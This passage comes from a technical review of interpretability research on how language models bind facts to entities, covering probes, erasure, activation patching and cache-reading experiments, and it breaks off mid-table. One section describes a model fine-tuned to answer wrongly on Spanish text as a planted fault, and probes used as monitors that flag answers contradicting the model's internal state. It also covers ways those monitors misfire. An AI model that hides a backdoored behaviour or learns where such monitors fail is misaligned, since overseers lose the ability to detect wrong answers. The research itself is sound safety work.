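The orthogonal slots suggest how a model could use the copy so selectively. An attention head that finds tall characters has a query that matches keys with "tall" in the current-entity slot. If the head's key computation keeps the two slots apart, "tall" in the prior-entity slot adds little to the dot product, so the head gives Bob's tokens little attention. The question about names requires this separation, because a head that matched either slot could attend to Bob's tokens and return "Bob". Either copy would give the right answer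 to whether anyone is tall, but the model may use the same heads for both questions. This explanation is plausible but untested, and orthogonal directions in the residual stream need not stay orthogonal once a head has computed its keys.

### Could a stronger copy explain the null results?

Alice's trait is easier to decode at her own tokens than at Bob's, so the model might read both copies of the trait but give the one at Bob's tokens too little weight to change the answer.

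When Bogdan and Lindsey patched the sentences about Bob and David in the experiment on names, the sentences about Alice and Carol still held the original pairing. The model may have had two conflicting sources and relied on the stronger one. This objection is reasonable, but a weaker source should still have moved the logits a little, and they saw no movement.

The experiment on whether anyone is tall is harder to dismiss. Nobody in the recipient text is tall, so the list contains no stronger copy of "tall". A single match is enough to justify "yes", and the patch puts one at Bob's tokens. If the model used the prior-entity slot for this question, the patch should have had some effect. The model may require the two copies to agree, but that seems an unlikely way to check for a trait.

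A more direct test is to hide the original and see whether the model uses the copy instead. Wu and Shomali did this with short programs, such as one that sets `b = 18` and then runs `a = b + 1`, so that the tokens of the second line can carry the value of `b`. After the model had processed the whole program, they blocked the attention of the question and answer tokens to the line that sets `b`. Accuracy fell from 0.933 to 0.000 although the value could still be recovered from the second line, so the copy couldn't replace the original. The model does use the second line to decide which earlier line to read.

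Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, found a case where later copies do help when the original is hidden. In one of their example histories, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model has to give the creator's employer, either now or according to the earlier records.

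The researchers hid the replaced records from the question but kept the later cache entries, which the model had computed while those records were visible. For comparison, they also recomputed the later entries with the records hidden, keeping every token at its original position. The table shows accuracy on 600 questions of each type.

| Model | Earlier state, original entries | Earlier state, rebuilt | Current state, original entries | Current state, rebuilt |
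|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

The original cache entries raise accuracy on the earlier state by 20 to 41 points, so the models must be reading information in them that came from the hidden records. The same entries lower accuracy on the current state in the two Qwen models. For Llama, the difference on the current state is small enough to be chance.

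These results seem to conflict with Wu and Shomali's, but the later entries may again be helping the model locate the answer. In 520 of the 600 cases, the right answer about the earlier state still appeared in the visible text. Hiding the record about Mignola, for example, leaves the words "Dark Horse Comics" visible but hides the reason for choosing them over "Pixar". When Zhou and colleagues instead deleted the old records and processed the rest afresh, almost all of the net loss relative to hiding the records came from those 520 cases. This pattern would result if the later entries mainly helped the model choose among visible names, but the experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism.

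So a stronger copy probably doesn't explain the null result on whether anyone is tall. It could still explain the result for the question about names, which could be tested by hiding the sentence about Alice from the answer position. But if the model then used Bob's tokens, that would show only that it *can* use the copy when the original is missing.

### When one token must carry two facts

If models retrieve facts only from the current-entity slot, they should have trouble with sentences that put two facts on one token. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At "Alice prepares", the text hasn't yet stated what she prepares. The first token that can link Alice to food is "food", and the same token has to link Bob to food.

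The test used 100 pairs of sentences, with questions about all four links in each. Guessing between the two objects gives 50% accuracy. A model that stored one link per object and guessed the other would reach 75%, so a score at that level doesn't show that a model has understood the sentence.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models available for the test, answered correctly most consistently. Within each family, the more capable model always did better.

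Two control conditions support the explanation based on shared tokens. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". This sentence has two people and one object, but the model can store each link at a person's name.

We don't know how the successful models manage it, because researchers outside the companies can't inspect their activations. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might compress each person and action into a single vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots, or store one of the links at the next token, in which case no token would have to hold two facts. The test prevents the model from reasoning in text before it answers. A model allowed to do so could rewrite the sentence as two simple ones and avoid the problem.

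The restriction to the current-entity slot may therefore hold only in some models. We would need to repeat the four interventions in a model that handles these sentences well before extending their null results to it.

### Decoding facts when the model answers wrongly

In the experiments so far, the model answers from one copy of a fact and ignores another. The answer can also be wrong while the original copy is intact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for such cases in Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer, instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each text gives two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods, and the probe must recover all six facts from the activations.

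A *propositional probe* first finds the relevant words, then pairs them. For the first step, Feng and colleagues built a linear probe for each of four domains (60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations). Each value i has a direction u(i), the average activation for that value minus the average over the domain. At a token with activation h, the probe returns the value with the highest u(i)·h, or nothing if every score is below a threshold.

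For the second step, they needed a measure of whether a name and an attribute belong together. Binding IDs supply one, provided that the researcher can find the directions that carry them. Feng and colleagues looked for these directions by testing which ones change the model's answers:

1. Take a text with two people and two countries. Move the binding vectors of the two people to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and its average probability for the correct country is about 0.5.
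2. Add a small vector x to one name and subtract it from the other. Do the same with a vector y for the countries.
3. Let F(x, y) be the new average probability of the correct country. It rises above 0.5 when x and y together restore the pairing.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, which shows which directions for names work with which directions for countries. Factor it as H = U S Vᵀ and keep the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120.

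The similarity between two activations is then

d(h₁, h₂) = h₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ h₂.

For each country, food or occupation it finds, the probe chooses the name with the highest similarity. Unlike an ordinary probe, it takes its pairing directions from changes in the model's answers. Swapping two names' activations along these 50 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers. So the model uses these directions to answer this type of question, at least when it answers normally.

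Feng and colleagues built the probe from simple template sentences and tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. They then made the model's answers unreliable in two ways. In some tests, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the text. In another, they fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, as a malicious developer might to plant a hidden fault.

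The next table gives two scores each for the model's answers and the probe. The exact score is the share of texts with all six facts right. The overlap score (the Jaccard index) is the number of facts shared by the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. If the probe assigns one country to the wrong person, five facts match out of seven, for a score of 0.71.

| Text and condition | Model's answers: exact | Model's answers: overlap | Probe: exact | Probe: overlap |
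|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

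The instruction hardly changed the probe's results but made the model's answers much worse. But an overlap of 0.49 corresponds to roughly four correct facts out of six, so the model followed the instruction only some of the time.

The result for the fine-tuned model is harder to interpret. The probe recovered all six facts in only 9% of texts, down from 26%. Its overlap was 0.68, still far better than the 0.29 it scored on Spanish stories with random pairing directions, so most of the information remained. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a few of the facts, or it may just have shifted the activations away from those the probe was built on.

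Feng and colleagues conclude that the model can form an accurate internal description of the text and still give answers that contradict it. The data support this, but they don't show that the model ignored the description. To answer the opposite of "nurse", a model needs the information that the right answer is "nurse". It may well have read the correct fact and then computed a different answer from it. By contrast, editing the prior-entity copy made almost no difference to the model's answer about who was tall.

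In a third test, on gender stereotypes, the internal description was partly wrong. The texts stated the gender of people in two occupations. When this went against the stereotype, both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate, but the probe was much less affected. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage in a comparison that uses this method as a baseline. The stereotype seems to affect both how the model pairs the words and how it answers from those pairs.

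### What this means for monitors

Feng and colleagues suggest that propositional probes could eventually monitor models while they run, to catch attacks and unintended biases. Their results support a monitor that compares the decoded facts with the model's answer and flags disagreements. The probe alone would not detect the "opposite" instruction, because it recovers almost the same facts with and without that instruction.

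In these tests, however, the facts were all in the text, so an overseer could also check the answer by reading the text or giving it to another model. Reading activations has a clearer advantage when the text doesn't determine the answer, or when the overseer wants to know where an error arose. The gender test comes closest to showing where an error arose, since it partly separates a wrong pairing from a wrong answer.

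A monitor also has to attribute what it decodes to the right entity. If a probe finds "tall" at Bob's full stop, the monitor might report that Bob is tall when the trait is Alice's. Bogdan and Lindsey point to the same risk with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. Researchers often label a feature by the text around the tokens where it is strongest, so they could mislabel a feature that describes the previous character.

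Propositional probes have a related problem with word order. When the text introduced Alice and Bob, then gave Bob's country before Alice's, the probe matched both people to the correct countries in 44% of texts. Independent random pairing would be right 25% of the time, and matching by order alone would always be wrong. Requiring each person to have a different country raised the score to 76%. The similarity measure also separated the second and third people poorly in texts with three people.

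Updates are probably harder still. Feng and colleagues tested only texts in which nothing changes, and they name state changes as a possible extension. In the running example, their method would compare "sock" with the three box letters and most likely choose S, because the words that introduce the sock come before the swap. If Oh and Demberg are right about how models handle the swap, the model also starts from this outdated pairing when it answers. The probe's output for the sock would be Box S while the model correctly answered "sock" for Box R, so a monitor that flags such disagreements would raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the monitor would also have to decode the swap and apply it to the pairs.

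## Erasing or replacing only the decoded direction

To test whether the model's answer depends on the information a probe has decoded, researchers can edit only the directions the probe uses. They either erase these directions or replace their content with content from another run. Patching the whole vector can't test this because it changes everything stored at the token.

### Erasure by projection

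A linear probe computes its scores from A h + b. Any part of h that A turns into zero has no effect on the scores, and the set of all such vectors is the *null space* of A. To erase what the probe reads, we project h onto this null space. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that together span the rows of A. Then

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h.

The term U Uᵀ h is the part of h that affects the probe. Once we subtract it, A h′ is zero for every text, so the probe always gives the same answer.

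Suppose activations have only two dimensions and a probe separates "sock" from "rabbit" along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). If the vector for the sock is (2, 1), then u·h = 2, and subtracting 2u leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the vector for the rabbit is (−0.4, −2.2), then u·h = −2, and adding 2u also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors are identical after this change, so later layers can't use them to determine which object the box holds.

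Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and one probe rarely uses all the information they contain about a property. If a third coordinate were +1 for the sock and −1 for the rabbit, erasing u would not change it, and a new probe could still recover the object perfectly. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which introduced erasure as a test of whether a model uses what a probe finds, therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until the latest one does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label. It then measures how much worse the model performs its ordinary task.

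Removing directions can hurt a model's performance whatever those directions contain. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They tested BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions, on predicting a word from that word's final vector. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
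|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse parts of speech. Erasing them lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Phrase boundaries give the clearest negative result. A probe could detect phrase starts with accuracy far above the 59% reached by always giving the most common answer, yet BERT predicted words no worse without that information. The control matters for grammatical relations (first row), because removing 738 random directions already nearly destroys the vector.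 Erasing the relations lowered accuracy by only five more points, which is weak evidence that BERT needs them here, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties it uses.

The mistakes a model makes after erasure can also show what information it lost. When BERT predicted hidden words without part-of-speech information, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 places for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage wouldn't produce errors so specific to grammatical type.

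Erasure can also remove too much, because a probe may use features that only correlate with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Erasure can also remove too little, because it targets only information that a linear classifier can find. After researchers erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes in later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because those layers had made the property linearly decodable again. So if an erasure in an early layer doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have rebuilt the information before using it.

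Setting the projection u·h to zero can move it outside its normal range. If the projection is 3 for the rabbit and 5 for the sock, the layers above may respond to zero as an extreme value. Setting it to the average, 4, avoids this problem.

### A removal tag at two tokens

Tang and colleagues used erasure to find out how a model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2." Their global and local probes had predicted where objects are. For removals, they trained 700 new *ternary* probes, one for each box-object pair, to predict whether the object has never been in the box, is in it, or has been removed from it.

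In CodeLlama-13B, the probes could decode "removed" at both "jar" and "2", and were more accurate at the box number. This advantage seems to come from instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". At "apple", neither box has been named yet, so the probe can't determine which one loses the apple and which one gains it. Without the move instructions, the probes at the object were almost perfect and those at the box number became considerably worse. Accuracy at the box number also fell steadily as the number of operations in a text increased, while accuracy at the object stayed roughly stable.

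The tags describe only the current instruction. When Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number to recover the state of every pair mentioned so far, the probes performed close to the chance level of one in three.

They then erased the probe directions at one token and one layer and let the model write its answer. For each operation, they used 100 texts that the model had answered correctly before the edit. If an edit to a removal succeeds, the answer should include the removed object along with the others in the box. If an edit to "Put the watch into Box 1" succeeds, the answer should omit the watch but still list the box's original contents.

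| Tag erased | At the object's token | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| "Removed", after a remove instruction | The object returns when the edit is in an early layer | The object doesn't return |
| "Exists", after a put instruction | The new object disappears, but often the original contents do too | The new object disappears and the original contents stay, in a few early layers |

Move instructions behaved like a removal from one box and a put into the other. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

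Changing the layers or the type of edit at the box number also failed to bring the removed object back into the model's answer. Tang and colleagues tried erasing the tag from the first layer up to each higher layer, erasing it from each layer to the last, pushing the vector across the probe's decision boundary, and strengthening the "exists" tag. So the probes can decode the removal at the box number, but the model doesn't need that information to leave the object out.

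The "exists" tag shows that the model does use the box number token. A put instruction has to connect an object with a box, and the box number is the first token by which both have been mentioned. The partial effect at the object's token is harder to interpret. About 80% of the errors there named an object mentioned just before or after the right one, which suggests that a positional signal survived the erasure. The model usually still named the same number of objects, so it may store that number separately.

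The positive result for removals would be stronger with a random-subspace control, which Tang and colleagues don't report. If an edit destroyed the word "jar" in "Remove the jar", the model might ignore the instruction and name the jar again, which would count as a success even though the edit had destroyed the object's identity instead of a removal tag. Editing the same number of random directions would show how often that happens.

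Editing "jar" in layer 3 also changes the information that can reach the token "2" from it in later layers, so the edit may remove the tag at the box number as well as the one at the object. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the tag at the box number would be too weak to work alone. Running the box-number probes after the edit would show whether that tag is still there.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

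In "Remove the hat from Box 0", the model processes "hat" before the box number, so the vector at "hat" can't contain which box the instruction names. If the model relies on a tag at that token to omit the hat from its answer, it will tend to omit the hat whichever box the instruction named.

The effect on the model's logits supports this. When Tang and colleagues added a remove instruction to a text, the logits of most objects in the text rose, but the removed object's logit rose much less, so that object fell in the ranking. It still fell, but by less, when the question was about a different box from the one in the instruction. This difference suggests that part of the mechanism depends on the box but is too weak to determine the answer.

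In the original box task, a global removal causes no errors, because every object appears once and no instruction removes something from a box it isn't in. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a global removal would give the wrong answer. The failure rate is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the object's token in the best single layer made the model include the object.

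| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failures | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

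The second situation is the best test because the pill texts are unambiguous. In the first, a reader could reasonably suppose that the writer meant to remove the hat but named the wrong box. Even with the pill texts, both models often left out the pill in Box 3.

CodeLlama also omits objects for other reasons. On ordinary removals, it omitted about 17% of the objects it should have named, so some of its failures would have happened without a global tag. But the 56% failure rate is far above that background rate. The tag predicted these failures and erasing it repaired most of them, which together is better evidence than either result alone.

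The peach texts show a limit of the global account. Llama-3.1-70B failed on only about three of the 300 texts (1%), so a later put instruction can override the tag in that model. With so few failures, its 50% repair rate means little. CodeLlama failed often, but erasing the tag rarely helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that these texts also require the model to apply the instructions in the right order, which erasing a tag can't fix.

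### Brackets, where the decoded geometry seems unnecessary

The evidence on removal covers one decoded label at two tokens. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* compares several kinds of decodable information in small models that must close brackets correctly. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, called the *top of the stack*. *Depth* is the number of brackets open at that point, and *distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

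The models have two layers with one attention head each. Their accuracy was between 98.2% and 100% on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. In the basic version with 64-dimensional vectors, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

Erasing the depth directions had no effect in four harder versions of the task, and erasing only a few distance directions had almost none. But masking the second layer's attention from each closing position to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 0.967. The researchers did this by setting that one score to minus infinity before the softmax. Masking a random connection lowered accuracy by only 0.014.

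The results suggest that the model retrieves the right bracket through attention and doesn't need the decoded depth or distance. For depth, this is less surprising because success is measured by the type of the closing bracket, which depends only on the top of the stack. In these texts, depth determines whether the sequence may end, which it can do only when no bracket is open, and whether a bracket must close because the limit has been reached. A model could use depth for both decisions even if changing it had no effect on the type of the closing bracket.

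Another reason the result for distance is hard to interpret is that the probe predicted distance poorly. Its predictions were somewhat correlated with the true distances, but its R² was −0.17, so always predicting the average would have given a smaller squared error. Erasing what the probe found therefore provides little evidence about whether the model uses distance.

The random-subspace control gave an unexpected result. Removing random directions was *more* harmful than removing the ones that the distance probe used.

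| Directions removed, out of 64 | Accuracy change, distance directions | Accuracy change, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| 64 | −0.931 | −0.959 |

As Elazar and colleagues use the control, erasing a property gives no evidence that the model uses it unless the erasure does more damage than a random one. Here the random erasure does so much more damage that the distance directions must be unusually unimportant for this output. A random subspace overlaps a little with everything in the vector, including the information needed for the output step, while the probe's subspace largely avoids that information. In the last row, both erasures remove the whole vector.

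This could be because the probes use vectors from the final layer, after which there is no more attention. Erasing directions there tests whether the output step depends on them, but not whether earlier attention used the same geometry to find the right bracket.

A further experiment suggests that the decodable geometry helps to direct attention, even though the output doesn't need it later. The researchers mapped the probe directions into the space of the head's queries and keys and removed them there. With 8, 16 and 32 dimensions removed, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect, and keeping only those directions wasn't enough for the attention to work. The paper gives no matching figures for random directions, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the queries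 and keys.

An appendix has the strongest evidence that erasing a perfect probe's directions may not remove the information the model needs. A probe on the residual stream identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, but erasing its directions had a much smaller effect than masking the attention. The researchers consider this consistent with the model using the top of the stack in its attention pattern, not in the residual stream. But whatever attention retrieves can reach the output only through the residual stream, so the final vector must contain information about which closing bracket to favour. More likely, the erased directions weren't the only ones that carried this information.

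The masking result is limited because one of the models trained from a different random start solved the task with attention in the first layer, so masking the second layer would test the wrong place. In a similar experiment with subject–verb agreement, masking one connection in the second layer reduced three of four models to chance, but the fourth failed only when the researchers masked both layers.

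### When replacing a direction creates a new pathway

Erasing the decoded direction may have no effect even though the model uses the information. Replacing a direction can wrongly suggest that the model uses it, because the edit can change the answer even if the model never normally uses that direction.

To replace one direction v of length one, we copy the donor's projection onto it:

h′ = h(recipient) + [ v·h(donor) − v·h(recipient) ] v.

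The direction can come from a probe, but researchers often search for it with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching it makes the model give the intended answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching such a direction can produce those answers by combining two unrelated directions. Activations along the *causally disconnected* direction differ between donor and recipient but can't affect the output. Activations along the *dormant* direction could affect the output but normally don't vary.

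Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with the values (x, 0, x), and an output that adds 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the number. Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. We patch along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines only the first two units:

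1. The recipient's units are (1, 0, 1) and the donor's are (5, 0, 5).
2. Their projections onto v differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v changes the recipient's units to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network gives the donor's output even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, because the difference in the first unit activates the second. The second unit is zero for every real input.

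A feedforward block in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to write 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues searched the 3,072 numbers for the signal that determines which of two names the name mover heads copy, and compared the result with that from the residual stream after the same layer. They measured the share of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the patched model gave the other name the higher logit.

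| What the patch replaced | Feedforward: logit difference removed | Feedforward: answers changed | Residual stream: logit difference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

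Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole feedforward activation slightly strengthened the original answer, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect vanished when they dropped the disconnected part of the direction. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the block couldn't have learned anything about names.

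The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. For this direction, Makelov and colleagues defined the connected part as the part that the name movers' queries read, since no part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component. They consider the residual stream a safer place to patch because every change to a position goes through it. No earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, whereas the signal about names can bypass a feedforward block.

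### The dispute about whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the term "illusion". Their first objection is that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable can also have a disconnected part. A test that penalises any reliance on that part will reject good explanations along with bad ones.

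They demonstrate this with the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This loses 80% of the effect, so the true carrier counts as an illusion by this test.

The loss depends on scaling. The connected part has a length below one, and Wu and colleagues use it in the formula without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a patch of the line that the connected part spans, which requires rescaling it to length one. That patch gives exactly 5. But it also gives 5 for the combination of the disconnected and dormant units, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both connected parts lie along it. So with rescaling,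 both directions pass the test, and this small network can't be used to show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's feedforward block writes to 768 dimensions, so this particular difficulty doesn't apply there.

The second objection is that the effect is small. Patching the feedforward direction changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowered a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the difference. That seems right for studying a component's contribution, but it doesn't justify calling the direction the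 place where the model stores the information.

Makelov and colleagues also report illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that these directions were fitted and tested on the same pair of facts. A learned direction, like a probe, can fit its training cases without generalising, so one trained to turn "sock" into "cup" should also be tested on new objects, boxes and wording.

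The two groups agree more about the GPT-2 results than about the name. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward block, close to the original figures. They think hidden pathways, when they exist, are interesting facts about the network. In their view, the small network can equally be seen as computing x − x + x, where several copies of the input partly cancel. Makelov and colleagues think such cancelling copies are possible but find it implausible that every feedforward block between two communicating components would contain them.

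If replacing one direction inside an activation has an effect but replacing the whole activation doesn't, the edit may have created that effect, so the result may not show what the model normally uses. This warning still applies because the comparison doesn't rely on the disputed split into connected and disconnected parts.

Liu and Chen's later check on neuron ranges can also partly help. If applied to the patched layer, it would catch the second unit in the small network, because that unit is always zero until the patch sets it to 2. But a learned direction in GPT-2 can spread the change over thousands of neurons, each of which may stay within its range, so the check could miss it.

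### What "not necessary" means

Suppose a probe decodes "Box R: sock" at the full stop after the swap, and erasing the probe's directions there doesn't change the model's answer, "sock". This would show that the model can answer this question without those directions at that position and layer, with the rest of its activations still available. It would count against a simple account in which the model, at the colon, retrieves the object only from those directions.

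If erasing the direction has no effect, the model may still use the decoded contents. As with a failed patch, it may have another copy or compensate through self-repair, and later layers may rebuild what the edit removed, as they did in BERT. The model may also store the starting contents and the swap in separate directions, and erasing a linear estimate of the result could leave those in place.

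Some of these possibilities are easy to test. A new probe trained on the edited activations can show whether the state is still decodable at that token, and probes in later layers can show whether it returns. As with patching, editing every token of the swap sentence over a range of layers accounts for nearby copies of the state. If the answer still doesn't change under these tests, and editing random directions does measurable harm, the negative result is much stronger. Tang and colleagues' result at the box number provides some of this evidence, since it held over ranges of layers and for several kinds of edit.

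A negative result also needs some evidence that the edit works, as the perfect probe in the bracket experiments showed. For the swap, the experimenter could ask the model a second question that is more likely to depend on the same token, such as which box Box R traded with. If the erasure changed that answer but not the answer about the sock, we could be fairly confident that it had removed something the model uses but doesn't need for naming the object.

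## Training a new reader on an unchanged cache

A probe on one vector can miss information that is spread over an operation's cache entries. Wu and Shomali look for such information by using the language model itself as the decoder. The base model writes its cache as usual. They then hide everything except the operation's entries and train the model to answer from those. If training makes the answers correct, the entries must have contained information that the untrained model wasn't retrieving.

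### The writer and the reader

In the box version of the task, description lines such as "Box F has the needle." give the initial contents. The operation is "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B.", and the prompt ends with "Box F contains:". The swap line names two boxes but no item. Each example runs in two stages:

1. The base model processes the description and the swap, and stores keys and values at every layer. In this role, Wu and Shomali call it the *writer*.
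2. The same network processes the question and the answer with an adapter switched on. The adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs. With the adapter on, the network is the *reader*. It can attend to the swap line but not to any description line.

Training adjusts only the adapter, to make the correct item more probable. It can't add information to the cache. The writer always runs with the adapter off and its weights never change, so a given text produces the same cache throughout training. The adapter is active only at the question and answer positions, which come after the swap line and so can't affect that line's cache entries.

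The reader can't get the answer from the visible text either. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the items, so with the description hidden, the visible text is identical for both members of a pair. Any information about which item to name must come from the swap line's keys and values.

Training could still help in other ways, such as by teaching the reader the answer format. To control for this, Wu and Shomali trained a second adapter on the same texts, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but with the description visible. They hid it only during the test. They call this *ordinary fine-tuning*, and they call the version with the description hidden during both training and testing *isolation training*.

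### What the swap line contains

The table shows how often the most probable next word was the item now in the box when the description was hidden. Each of the 32 sets of items had two questions. The ranges cover both questions and three training runs.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Isolation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
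| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

All three untrained models named a box involved in the swap in every case, so they could still read the swap line. When Wu and Shomali hid the swap line too, the share of cases in which the models named such a box fell to between 0.31 and 0.50.

The untrained models also picked up some information about the items. Wu and Shomali replaced the swap line's keys and values with those from a donor text with different items. In Llama-3.2-1B, this shifted the logits towards the donor's item in all 32 cases, by 1.5 on average compared with a donor that differed in a way irrelevant to the question. That shift multiplies the odds of the donor's item against the recipient's by about 4.5. But the model's answer changed to the donor's item in only one case, because other words remained more probable than either item. The average shift was larger in Llama-3.1-8B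 (4.2) and Mistral-7B (11.4), but the answer changed in none of the 32 cases for Llama-3.1-8B and three for Mistral-7B.

Each short test program assigned values from 10 to 25 to four variables and then swapped two of them. On 300 new programs, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 15% of cases without training, 11% to 14% after ordinary fine-tuning and 61% to 69% after isolation training. In a separate check, Wu and Shomali patched the swap line from a donor that shared none of the recipient's values, and the trained readers' accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%. This is good evidence that these readers take the answer from the swap line's cache entries.

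### Only the variables involved in the operation

A swap both reads and changes the two boxes it names, so we can't tell from swaps whether reading or changing a box makes its value recoverable. An assignment such as `a = b + 1` separates the two, because it reads `b`, changes `a`, and doesn't involve the other variables.

Wu and Shomali trained readers on questions about all four variables and tracked the loss. Guessing evenly among the sixteen possible values gives a loss of 2.77. The training losses are averages over the first and last 64 steps for one reader per operation.

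| Variable in the question | `a = b` | `a = b + 1` |
|---|---|---|
| `a`, which the operation changes | 2.34 → 1.09 | 2.43 → 1.34 |
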